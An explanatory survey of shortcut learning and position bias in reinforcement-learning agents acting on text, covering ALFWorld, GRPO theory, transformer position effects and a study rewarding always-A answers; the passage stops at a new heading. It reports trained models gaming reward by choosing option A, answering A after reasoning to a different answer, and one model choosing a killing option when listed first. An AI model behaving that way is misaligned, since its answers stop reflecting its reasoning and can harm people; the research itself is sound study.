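# Shortcut learning and positional biases in reinforcement-learning agents that act on text descriptions

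## How text-acting agents are trained, and what counts as a shortcut

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a scoring rule returns a number (the reward), and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A text-acting agent is a policy (a rule for choosing actions, today usually a large language model) that receives a written description of a situation and answers with an action in words or the label of a listed option. Shortcut learning happens when such an agent earns its reward through an incidental feature of the prompt, such as the usual position of the right option in a list, without needing to understand the text. Training scores do not reveal the shortcut as long as that feature coincides with the right answer, but shuffling the list shows whether the agent relies on position.

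### One step of a household game

Much of the research takes place in text games. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) presents a Microsoft framework of the same name that automatically generates these games, with rooms, objects, a quest and written descriptions. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) uses the framework to make text versions of household chores. It has 3,553 training tasks of six types, such as heating an object and then putting it somewhere.

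Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, print one complete ALFWorld step. The task is to clean a mug and put it in the coffee machine. The agent has taken six steps, and the prompt repeats the last two. The current observation places it at a dining table that holds a cup, a peppershaker, a plate, a potato, a saltshaker, a soap bottle and a spoon, but no mug. The prompt also includes an admissible-action list, the list of currently permitted actions that many text environments show the agent at every step. This one has about three dozen entries, from "examine diningtable 2" to "take spoon 3 from diningtable 2". The agent reasons in writing and then writes one action. A sensible choice here would be to walk somewhere it has not searched yet, but the agent would not be told whether that was a good move. The reward is 10 if the agent finishes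 the task within 50 steps and 0 if it does not, with a deduction of 0.1 for an invalid action.

The list is in roughly alphabetical order, with "go to cabinet 10" right after "go to cabinet 1" because computers sort strings that way. Microsoft's *Source code for textworld.envs.tw* sorts the commands to keep their order the same from one run to the next. This is a reasonable engineering choice, but it makes an action's position depend on its verb. A "clean" command sorts ahead of every "examine" and "go to" command, so an agent at the sink with a dirty mug would find the right action at or near the top. The list also repeats the observation, since its seven "take" entries name the seven objects on the table. An agent could therefore choose actions from the list and ignore the description, and audits of trained agents examine this possibility.

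WebShop, the other environment that Feng and colleagues use, is a simulated online shop with more than 1.1 million products, where the agent searches, clicks and buys. Its action list comes from the search interface and the clickable elements of the current page. These formats are still in use. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (October 2026) and *BLPO* (November 2026) both give their ALFWorld agents the admissible actions in almost the same prompt.

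Formally, a text game is a partially observable Markov decision process. At each turn *t*, the game has a state *s* that the agent never sees directly. The agent receives an observation *o* that depends on the state and on its previous command, issues a new command, and gets a reward *r*. Its goal is to maximise the expected sum of γ^t · r_t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Rewards are rare. Côté and colleagues put the typical rate at one positive reward every 10 to 20 steps, even for an agent following the best route.

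### Scoring, naming or writing an action

Some agents score each candidate action separately. The Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network, an early design that Côté and colleagues describe, encodes the observation and each candidate action *a* as vectors and combines them into a value, Q(s, a) = g(f_s(o), f_a(a)). The formula doesn't include the action's position in the list, so shuffling the list doesn't change the scores.

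Other agents choose an action by giving a letter or a number. TextWorld can convert any game it generates into a multiple-choice game, in which the agent outputs only an index into the list of admissible commands. In such a game, "always answer 1" is a complete policy that requires no reading.

In the remaining format, the agent writes its own commands. The original ALFWorld agent did this token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), with no list to choose from, and it learned by imitating an expert rather than from reward. Current language-model agents fall between choosing from a list and writing freely. They write the command out in full, but the prompt lists the options, so they can just copy a line. An agent that copies can favour the top line just as easily as one that answers "1".

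### From reward to behaviour

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and builds its answer by sampling from those probabilities. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) defines policy-gradient methods as those that directly estimate the gradient of expected reward with respect to the model's parameters. With these methods, the trainer samples an answer, calculates its advantage (how much better it scored than some baseline) and adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The size of the adjustment depends on the answer's score, regardless of why it received that score.

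Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's mean. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a way to do without the separate value model that earlier methods needed. The usual formula for the advantage of answer *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Feng and colleagues' experiments use groups of eight attempts. If two of eight attempts at the mug task succeed and none contains an invalid action, the rewards are two 10s and six zeros. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 4.33, so each success gets an advantage of (10 − 2.5) / 4.33 ≈ +1.73 and each failure gets −2.5 / 4.33 ≈ −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would give advantages of +7.5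 and −2.5.

Every action in a successful attempt gets the same advantage of +1.73, including any pointless visit to a dining table. Feng and colleagues add a second advantage that compares actions taken from the same state. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 72.8% to 86.7%. The second advantage better identifies which actions worked, but it doesn't indicate what in the prompt led the agent to choose them.

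If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) treats this as a general bottleneck for learning. Zero advantages also mean that an agent that earns full reward in every attempt through a shortcut, such as taking the first option, gets no signal to change that habit.

The starting model matters as well, because training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially had about a 3.5% chance of producing it, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned to do so. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never did. Almost any model, by contrast, picks the first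 item of a short list often enough from the start for training to reinforce it.

### A choice between two options

Suppose the agent is at the sink with the dirty mug, and the prompt contains two options, "A. clean the mug" and "B. put the mug on the shelf". Other training prompts involve other objects and chores, but the right answer is listed first in nine out of ten of them.

"Take the first option" is then a shortcut, a rule that earns reward on the training distribution through an incidental cue and fails when the cue no longer goes with the right action. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the shortcut averages 0.9 per prompt. An agent that reads the text but misunderstands one prompt in five averages 0.8, so the shortcut earns more for a while, although an agent that read perfectly would earn 1.

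That last advantage disappears if the right answer always comes first. The reward is then confounded, meaning that it is correct on every training example but an incidental cue predicts it equally well. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built such a case from school mathematics questions by always putting the correct answer at option A. Every answer they rewarded was right, but choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problem.

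Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, and label bias is a tendency to choose it because of its symbol, such as the letter A. In the mug example the letter A always comes first, so the two biases produce the same answers. Telling them apart takes both reordering the options and relabelling them, which means changing which letter goes with which option without moving the options. The table shows the action that each of three simple policies would choose.

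| The list, top line first | Reads the text | Takes the top line | Takes the letter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. clean, B. shelf | clean | clean | clean |
| A. shelf, B. clean | clean | shelf | shelf |
| B. clean, A. shelf | clean | clean | shelf |
| B. shelf, A. clean | clean | shelf | clean |

Swapping the texts while keeping the letters fixed, as in the second row, reveals an agent that ignores the text, but not whether it chooses by position or by letter. Changing the letters without moving the texts, as in the third row, detects only an agent that chooses by letter. Moving each option together with its letter, as in the fourth row, detects only an agent that chooses the top line.

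*PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose D, the last option, for 22 of 50 questions. Asking each question again with the option texts moved between fixed letters, then taking a majority vote, raised accuracy from 0.84 to 0.92. Because the letters stayed in place, this didn't show whether the system favoured the letter D or the last position. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, name option positions and label symbols as separate sources of bias. In the related task of writing multiple-choice questions, *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models placed the correct answer unevenly among the letters, and that removing the letters shifted it towards the first position. ALFWorld's action list has no letters, so an agent there can have a position bias but not a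 label bias.

A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ only in the cue, used to measure how much the cue alone changes behaviour. Mishra and colleagues gave their models a choice between a harmful option and honest work, once with the harmful option at A and once at B. After training on questions whose answer was always A, their most susceptible model picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was at A and in none when it was at B. The untrained version almost never picked it in either position. The test used a single prompt, sampled 50 times per condition, but the swap rules out a preference for the harmful text as the explanation. Mishra and colleagues call this a position policy, but it could equally be a letter policy, since the option's letter and position changed together.

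Permutation consistency, the broader measure, is how often a model chooses the same content when the options are reordered. It doesn't measure whether the choice is right, so an agent that always puts the mug on the shelf is perfectly consistent even when the task is to put it somewhere else.

A shortcut can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal after the distribution changes. For example, a video-game agent trained on levels with a coin at the end kept running to the end after researchers moved the coin. Reward hacking in the narrow sense involves a faulty reward that reinforces results its designers did not want, though many writers on language models use the term for both problems.

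### Where a skewed answer comes from

If an agent picks the first option too often, there are three quite different explanations, and studies often run them together.

The model may have had a positional bias before reinforcement learning. Researchers can check by testing the starting model on examples where the right answer appears equally often in each position. Without that baseline, they could wrongly attribute the finished agent's bias to reinforcement learning.

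Alternatively, training may have created the shortcut. The clearest evidence comes from training two copies of one model on the same questions, one with the cue and one without. Mishra and colleagues made this comparison and also tracked the models during training, finding that the preference for A grew as training continued. A cue can create a shortcut even when it is not perfectly reliable. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents that could call a search tool, and varied how often a superficial prompt cue was paired with search. The agents clearly searched needlessly on mathematics tasks when at least 80% of the examples containing the cue were paired with search, but this behaviour largely disappeared at 70% and below. The paper tested this threshold with only one cue and leaves open whether it holds for others.

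The third explanation is that the interface leaks information about the answer. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, stores the correct answer as option 1, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a study whose interface kept that order. Human participants chose option 1 on 38.2% of GPQA questions, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice sets with shuffled options. The paper attributes the gap to positional bias, but when option 1 is always correct, the rate of choosing it equals the participants' accuracy, so people who knew some of the answers would produce the same gap. Tests of language models can have the same flaw. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that some open-source evaluation frameworks put the correct answer at A by default. A model that already favours A scores higher on such a test without having learned anything, and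 reward training on prompts in that format would strengthen the bias.

In text games, the admissible-action list spares the agent the work of finding out which commands the game will accept, though it does not mark the right action. Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas, in *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, call such simplifications handicaps. Côté and colleagues measured how well an agent could score using only the list in a treasure hunt that gave +1 for the right object, −1 for the wrong one and 0 for neither. At the hardest level, with twenty rooms and locked doors, an agent picking at random from the list averaged 0.26, while two purpose-built agents that had to compose their own commands averaged 0.04. Côté and colleagues warn that the comparison is not like for like. Scores from games that show the list are partly due to the list, and only a baseline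 that gets the list and nothing else can show how much.

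## Theory: why reward alone does not rule out following option order

When the reward is confounded, as with the mathematics questions whose correct answer is always A, "choose the first option" and "choose the right option" earn the same reward. A more accurate reward wouldn't help, because the reward already scores every answer correctly. Mishra and colleagues call such a reward underspecified at the level of the policy. Grading the written reasoning as well would penalise an agent that can't solve the problem, but not one that solves it and then chooses the first option regardless of its solution.

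This is an underdetermination argument. The training evidence fits two policies equally well, so it does not determine which one a given agent will learn. The outcome depends partly on what the agent already tends to do, because training adjusts an existing model in small steps, and partly on how easily the model can extract each cue, because those steps mostly follow the direction that raises reward fastest.

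In most training data, the cue has exceptions, so a policy that reads the descriptions perfectly earns more reward than one that follows option order. But training may stall before it gets from following option order to reading perfectly.

### Two options and two weights

Take an agent that always sees two options, with the right one first with probability *p*. The agent has a weight *b* on position and a weight *c* on content. A number *k* between 0 and 1 stands for how readable the content is, meaning how clearly the model's internal representation of the text separates the right option from the wrong one. If a right choice earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

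J = p · s(kc + b) + (1 − p) · s(kc − b),

where s is the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability.

At b = c = 0 the agent picks at random. The gradient, the rate at which J rises as each weight grows, is (2p − 1)/4 for position and k/4 for content. Training moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. For text that is hard to read, with k = 0.2, the starting values are:

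| How often the right option is first (*p*) | Gradient on position | Gradient on content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Reward pushes the agent more strongly toward following position than toward using the text whenever 2p − 1 is greater than k. With hard text, this happens even when position is right only 61% of the time. With perfectly readable text (k = 1), the push toward position is never stronger, and the two are equal only when p = 1.

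The early lead then tends to last because it leaves the agent almost nothing to gain by reading. Suppose p = 1 and b has reached 4 while c is still 0. The agent takes the first option 98.2% of the time and collects 98.2% of the reward. The gradient on content has fallen from 0.05 to about 0.0035.

The same happens, less completely, when the cue has exceptions. At p = 0.9 and b = 4, the agent earns about 0.89, while a perfect reader would earn 1. Yet the gradient is 0.014 on position and 0.0035 on content, so the next step still strengthens the position habit four times as fast as it strengthens reading. The agent could learn otherwise from the exceptions, but it tries the second option in fewer than 2% of them, so it rarely receives the reward for it.

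Starting ability, by contrast, weakens the push toward position. An agent that begins with kc = 4 and b = 0 already answers 98.2% of prompts correctly by reading. Even at p = 1, its gradient on position is only 0.018, against 0.25 for the agent that starts from nothing. This may partly explain why larger Qwen2.5 models mostly resisted the always-A training of Mishra and colleagues. It can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B, which does well on these questions without the cue, collapsed onto A.

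### Shuffling once the habit has formed

If the options are now shuffled, so that p = 0.5, and training starts from b = 4 and c = 0, the gradient on position is exactly zero. Each option is right half the time, so an agent that can't read gains nothing by relying less on position. The gradient on content is not zero, but it is as small as before, at 0.0035. Once c rises above zero, the gradient on position turns negative, because the agent now goes against its position bias more often when doing so is correct. The old bias therefore fades only as the agent learns content. If the options are shuffled from the start, an agent with no position weight never has a gradient towards one. Mishra and colleagues' biased models recovered only partly, and unevenly, when training continued on shuffled questions.

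GRPO makes the wait longer because a group of answers that all earn the same reward gives no signal. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, give the probability of such a group as q^G + (1 − q)^G, where G is the number of independent answers in the group and q is the probability that each is correct. Our agent makes its habitual choice with probability 0.982, so about 86% of groups of eight contain only that choice.

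Average accuracy does not show how many groups are uniform. On shuffled prompts the agent is right half the time, and an agent with a 50% chance of being right on each prompt would produce uniform groups less than 1% of the time. But this agent has a 98.2% chance on half the prompts and a 1.8% chance on the rest. Nie and colleagues prove that such variation between prompts can only raise the share of uniform, and therefore wasted, groups. In their measurements on school mathematics, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 32.5% correct. If it had the same chance of solving every problem, 56% of groups of two would be uniform. The actual figure was 90%, because the model never solved most of the problems and always solved many of the others.

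In most groups where the answers vary, one of the eight differs from the rest. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. For an agent that can't read, the two cases are equally common, so the advantages cancel out on average.

Nie and colleagues' remedy is to give every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. With groups of four, this raised test accuracy from 28.4% to 73.8%. With groups of eight, ordinary GRPO reached 81.7% and the fixed scores 85.8%, so small groups caused much of the problem. Neither change would give the agent in the example a nonzero gradient on position. Fixed scores only double the expected gradient, so it would stay at zero.

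The difficulty goes beyond GRPO. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that the expected gradient for an input is at most 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3). Here L is the length of the output in tokens, γ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to its parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers. When nearly all the answers earn the same reward, σ is small and so is the gradient, even if that reward is poor. They warn of trouble when training tries to reverse an existing behaviour. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so inputs with small gradients still contribute little compared with the others.

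Razin and colleagues think that language models seldom have near-deterministic outputs, the extreme case of this problem. That is reasonable for long answers, but an agent that answers with a single letter can easily become near-deterministic.

Supervised training, which shows the model the right answer instead of scoring its attempts, doesn't stall in the same way. In the example with shuffled options and b = 4, maximising the log-probability of the right answer gives a gradient of −0.48 on position and 0.10 on content, compared with 0 and 0.0035 when maximising reward. A confident mistake produces a strong correction even if the model would almost never have sampled the right answer. Razin and colleagues found that a short supervised phase before reinforcement learning helped in practice. On some datasets, a supervised phase on 1% of the inputs was enough to reach 96% of the reward achieved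 with a supervised phase on all of them.

### What the example leaves out

A real network uses the same parameters for position and content, and k can rise during training as the model learns to represent the text better. Reasoning in writing before answering may also make the content much easier for the model to use, although its final choice can still follow position.

The example has two options, while the ALFWorld step described earlier had about three dozen. If the agent starts out equally likely to choose any of n options, and the first is right with probability p, the starting gradient for the first position is (p − 1/n)/n. With 36 options, this gradient is positive whenever the first is right more than 2.8% of the time, but it is small. Long episodes with a single reward at the end also add noise.

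Many trainers also add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, usually the one it started as. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when all rewards in a GRPO group are equal, only this penalty can still change the model. The penalty would tend to weaken a shortcut that training had created, but preserve a position bias that the starting model already had.

Finally, the formula for J averages over every possible answer, while actual training uses samples. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO as a natural curriculum because it learns most from prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. These are prompts of medium difficulty for an agent that reads the text, but the text's difficulty hardly affects which prompts they are when the agent chooses by position.

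### Easy cues against reliable ones

The example assumes that text is harder to use than position. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied how supervised classifiers trade off a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right label) against its availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input).

In one study, researchers trained networks on artificial data with two features. The "core" feature gave the right label 90% of the time, and the "shortcut" feature was no more reliable but had a larger scale in the input. When the two were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the shortcut. When its scale was 64 times larger, they relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would, even though it was right only 85% of the time. The optimal classifier is a useful baseline because some use of a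 second predictive feature is sensible. Deeper networks showed more of this bias. In a test with images, making one coloured shape larger than another had a similar effect.

Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks are not biased toward the more available feature, while networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) are. When two features are equally predictive, the ReLU network always relies more on the more available one. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks and uses several approximations. The bias toward position in the example above has a different cause, since the score there is linear in b and c. The easy cue has a head start, and the agent then earns by following it the reward that could have taught it the other cue.

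*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the correct label, so availability is not a fixed property of a cue. When one shortcut was present, the measure also missed others that the network learned later. In a list of actions, an option's position, letter and length can all predict the correct choice at the same time, so finding one shortcut doesn't rule out others.

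None of these experiments used agents, but a fixed answer such as "1" should also be highly available to an agent, because it only has to make one output more likely, whatever the prompt says. To choose by content, the agent has to relate the task, the situation and each option.

Policy gradients can also lead a network to confuse states that share a best action. In *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs*, El Asri and Trischler (2019) trained small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, in a maze where two places had the same best move. The networks often came to represent the two places as one, and then couldn't learn which was worth going to. One type of network failed in 14 of 50 runs and another in 10. Changing the rewards so that the best moves differed reduced the failures to 0 and 4.

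El Asri and Trischler saw the same problem in a TextWorld game in which the agent had to go west twice, for different reasons. The agent failed in 45 of 50 runs, but in only 3 when the training also rewarded varied behaviour. An agent that answers "1" in every state is an extreme case, since all of its states share the same best output and the reward gives it no incentive to tell them apart. Simpler networks without recurrence didn't have the problem in the maze, and they didn't test transformers, so the finding may not carry over to today's language models.

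### What each architecture can see

An agent can't follow list order if it never receives that order as input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), the design described earlier that scores each action separately. Its choice probabilities depend only on those scores, so each action keeps its probability when the list is reordered.

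Ji He and colleagues compared the deep reinforcement relevance network (DRRN), which scores each action separately, with a network that reads the description and all the actions together and has one output for each slot in the list. The slot-based network can learn to favor slot 1 by raising a single number. To keep the agents from remembering the order, they shuffled the actions every time any agent read the list. The DRRN averaged 18.7 points in one game and 11.2 in another, against 7.1 and 5.2 for a slot-based network of the same size. Another baseline that also scored actions one at a time got only 7.9 and 3.4, so not seeing the order doesn't explain the DRRN's higher scores.

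Reward alone also doesn't stop an agent from relying on the list of commands instead of the description. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) gives the example of "unlock box", whose presence on the list reveals that there is a locked box. A DRRN could give that command a high score in every situation and use it whenever it appeared. Some commands, such as "pick gold", look good in almost any situation.

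By contrast, a language model that reads the whole list in its prompt receives the order of the options as part of its input. Scoring each action separately doesn't remove this information if the list is still in the prompt. For example, the agents in Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, calculate a probability for each possible action, but their prompt already lists the possible actions in some order.

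### The length of an action

When a language model scores written actions, their length becomes a cue separate from their order. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which is below 1, so longer phrases tend to get lower scores.

An action of three tokens, each with probability 0.5, scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. A one-token action with probability 0.3 scores higher, although the model assigned a higher probability to each token of the longer action. If these are the only two actions, the agent picks the shorter one about 71% of the time. Length normalisation uses the average log-probability per token instead, which is equivalent to scores of 0.5 for the longer action and 0.3 for the shorter one. The agent then picks the longer action 62.5% of the time.

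Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on cooking and household tasks with a method they call TWOSOME. In one example, "pick up the tomato" was the best action but had more tokens than "serve the dish". They tried dividing each action's log-probability by its number of tokens and, separately, by its number of words.

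Dividing an action's log-probability by its number of tokens can overcorrect for length. For example, "chop" is split into the tokens "ch" and "op", and a model that has written "ch" is nearly certain to write "op" next. If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.95, the word has a probability of about 0.095, but the geometric mean per token is about 0.31. Dividing by the number of words instead avoids favoring words just because they are split into several tokens.

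Without normalisation, the agents learned quickly at first and then suddenly got much worse in three of the four tasks. Tan and colleagues explain that the imbalance speeds up training when the shorter actions happen to be sensible, but makes it unstable. With word normalisation, the agents learned the best policy in all four tasks. Each result averages only three runs. Aissi and colleagues adopted a length-normalised probability for their agents.

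The scoring formula favors short phrases before the agent receives any reward, but reward can strengthen this preference if short actions are often right. Tan and colleagues deliberately use another initial bias, language models' tendency to repeat words they have just read. Mentioning a tomato in the prompt makes tomato-related actions more likely, which helps the agent find useful actions early. An agent could also learn to rely on this word overlap, and its behavior would look like understanding as long as the prompt named the right object.

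### How position enters a transformer

Current language models are transformers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's representation with a weighted mix of the representations of other tokens. A causal mask allows each token to draw only on itself and the tokens before it. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), this mask turns a fully connected network of tokens into a one-way network with a built-in position bias.

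If each token in a three-token sequence spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the third token is an equal mix of all three after one layer. The next layer mixes these updated tokens. Because the second token is already half first token, the third becomes about 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. After another layer, the first token's share is 79%. Its share grows because it has the most paths to the last position, regardless of its content.

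*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network made only of causally masked attention layers with bounded weights, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of content.

Positional encodings, which give the model each token's position, can have the opposite effect. One kind lowers attention scores by m for each place of distance between tokens. According to Wu and colleagues, a token in a network with t layers then draws most on tokens about t/(e^m − 1) places back. For m = 0.5, that is roughly 18 places with 12 layers and 37 with 24. A stronger penalty therefore favours recent tokens, while a deeper network favours earlier ones. Rotary encoding (RoPE), common in current models, also favours nearby tokens, but more weakly.

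The theory predicted that models would put all their weight on the first token, which real models don't do. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by adding residual connections, which carry each token's own representation forward and add it to the output of attention. These connections favour recent tokens because they keep each token's information at its own position. Together with the mask and the encoding, they often produce a U shape, in which the beginning and end of the input have more influence than the middle. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, this version of the theory cut the average distance between predicted and measured influence from 0.62 to 0.09.

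Even if the first option affects the model's final state more than the others do, the model won't necessarily choose it. The model might favour that option, or it might just read it more accurately and reject it when it is wrong. The first option in an agent's prompt also usually follows a long description, so it isn't near the beginning of the input. Herasimchyk and colleagues also leave out the parts of the network that process each token separately. The theory gives good reason to expect order to matter, unless designers change the attention to remove its effect, but not to expect the model to favour any particular option.

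Wu and colleagues tested something closer to a choice between options. They trained small attention-only networks to find which of eight items matched a query and report its label. The matching item was equally likely to appear in any position during training, but the networks still did better when it came early. This position bias was stronger in networks with more layers.

They then trained networks on data where the match was always first or last. With a causal mask and no positional encoding, the networks learned the bias towards the first position but not the last. With RoPE or an older positional encoding, they learned both. A model with RoPE, such as those in the Qwen and Llama families, can therefore probably learn "take the last option" as well as "take the first" if training rewards it.

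## Training experiments that plant a misleading cue

Researchers don't know in advance which incidental cues predict the reward in an ordinary training set. To avoid this problem, they can plant a cue and compare the trained model with a copy that was never exposed to it.

### The right answer always at A

Of these experiments, the maths study by Mishra and colleagues most closely resembles the task of an agent that picks from a list. They took word problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and had a language model write three wrong options for each, based on common mistakes in the working. Filtering left 1,266 training questions. They made two versions of the training set, one with the right option shuffled among A, B, C and D, and one with it always at A. They trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on each version with GRPO, using up to three random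 seeds, and tested them on 135 new questions with shuffled options. The reward depended on the final letter and the format of the answer, but not on the reasoning.

After shuffled training, Llama 3.1-8B scored 82% and chose A on 26% of the test questions. After always-A training, it scored 31% and chose A on 94%. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell from about 67% to 26%, and it chose A 99% of the time after always-A training. Always answering A would score about 25% on this test, so both models' answers showed very little of their maths ability after that training. The sampling error on 135 questions is about four percentage points, far too small to explain these drops.

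The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy under the same always-A reward and seldom defaulted to A. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Llama 3.1-8B is slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B but collapsed. The timing of the collapse varied widely among the models that did collapse, even between runs of the same model with different random seeds.

The planted cue is as strong as possible, and Mishra and colleagues warn that weaker or different cues may have different effects. The models may also have learned to choose the option lettered A rather than the first option listed. Only a habit of choosing the first option would matter in an unlettered list like ALFWorld's.

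The training schedule may also have contributed to the collapse. The models answered with a letter alone in the first stage, gave the answer before the reasoning in the second, and reasoned first in the third. Few models can solve a multi-step word problem without writing anything down, so in the first stage even a model that is good at maths had trouble using the content of the question, while answering "A" was easy. The habit may have formed before the models could reason their way to an answer. Mishra and colleagues report no run that starts with reasoning, so their results don't show how much of the collapse comes from this schedule.

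### The right number and the wrong letter

One of the test questions concerns three juice boxes. Box A costs 4 dollars, box B costs 5 dollars more than A, and box C costs 7 dollars more than A. The question is how much more C costs than B, and the options are 3, 4, 1 and 2, in that order. After always-A training, Qwen2.5-3B worked out that B costs 9 dollars and C costs 11, and subtracted to get 2, which is option D, but it still answered A.

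Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling, meaning that the reasoning reaches the right answer but the model selects a wrong option. They measured it with a simple program that compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, and separately with a language model that judged the reasoning against a verified solution. The table gives the share of test questions with decoupling for five of the ten models, with the program's figure first and the judge's second.

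| Model | Shuffled training | Always-A training | Always-A, then shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% / 11.4% | 28.6% / 42.7% | 17.8% / 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% / 5.7% | 19.3% / 65.9% | 0.0% / 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% / 4.0% | 4.4% / 10.1% | 0.0% / 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% / 2.2% | 15.6% / 29.1% | 1.2% / 11.1% |
| Gemma 3-1B | 5.7% / 31.1% | 9.9% / 26.9% | 5.4% / 28.6% |

The correct option is not A in about three quarters of the shuffled questions, so a model that reasoned perfectly but always answered A would show about 75% decoupling. By the judge's count, Qwen2.5-3B came close to that rate. It could still do the maths, but its choice of letter no longer depended on the result.

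The two measures disagree by a factor of more than three for that model. The program probably misses cases, because it doesn't count reasoning that ends on some other number. The judge probably finds too many, because it reports 31% decoupling for Gemma 3-1B after shuffled training, where there was no planted cue to cause it, and slightly less after always-A training. The judge's figures for the weakest models are therefore poor evidence of the cue's effect. The increases for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1-8B are more reliable evidence, because both measures show them.

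Accuracy alone would not distinguish a model that can no longer do the maths from one that does the calculation and then answers A anyway, since both can get the same score on a shuffled test.

### Unrelated questions, and retraining

The habit of choosing A also spread to questions unrelated to the training. Mishra and colleagues tested the models on 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, with ten each from biology, computer science, logic, management and chemistry. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 72% to 80% of them after always-A training, depending on the seed, and on 24% to 32% after shuffled training. One run of Qwen2.5-3B went from 34% to 82%. With 50 questions, the sampling error is up to seven points, so these increases are real. The test is too small, though, to rank the models by how far the habit spread.

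In the choice described earlier between a harmful option and honest work, the harmful option was earning money by killing people. Qwen2.5-1.5B picked it in 84% of samples when it was at A. Qwen2.5-3B did so in only 26%, and most of the larger models almost never did. The prompt mentions the choice before the reasoning, and in the one answer that Mishra and colleagues print, the model picks the killing option and then describes it as morally reprehensible. The figure might have been lower if the prompt had put the reasoning first. Because this was a single prompt, the result shows that a preference for A can affect a moral choice, but not how often it would.

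Mishra and colleagues trained the always-A models for another 200 steps on the shuffled questions to see whether this would undo the habit. On the decoupling measure, Qwen2.5-3B recovered almost completely, while Qwen2.5-1.5B kept more than half of its decoupling. Recovery was worse outside maths. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, and two runs of Llama 3.2-3B chose it on 76% and 72%. Qwen2.5-1.5B also still picked the killing option in 70% of samples when it was listed as A.

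Shuffled questions give a confident agent only a weak gradient, which could explain why recovery is slow, but not why the habit fades in maths and stays elsewhere. The retraining used only maths questions and gave no extra reward for consistent answers across different orders, so perhaps the models learned to treat maths questions differently and kept their default behaviour on other questions. Whatever the reason, a developer who tested such a model only on the kind of question used for retraining could wrongly conclude that it was repaired.

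### A cue that sets off needless searches

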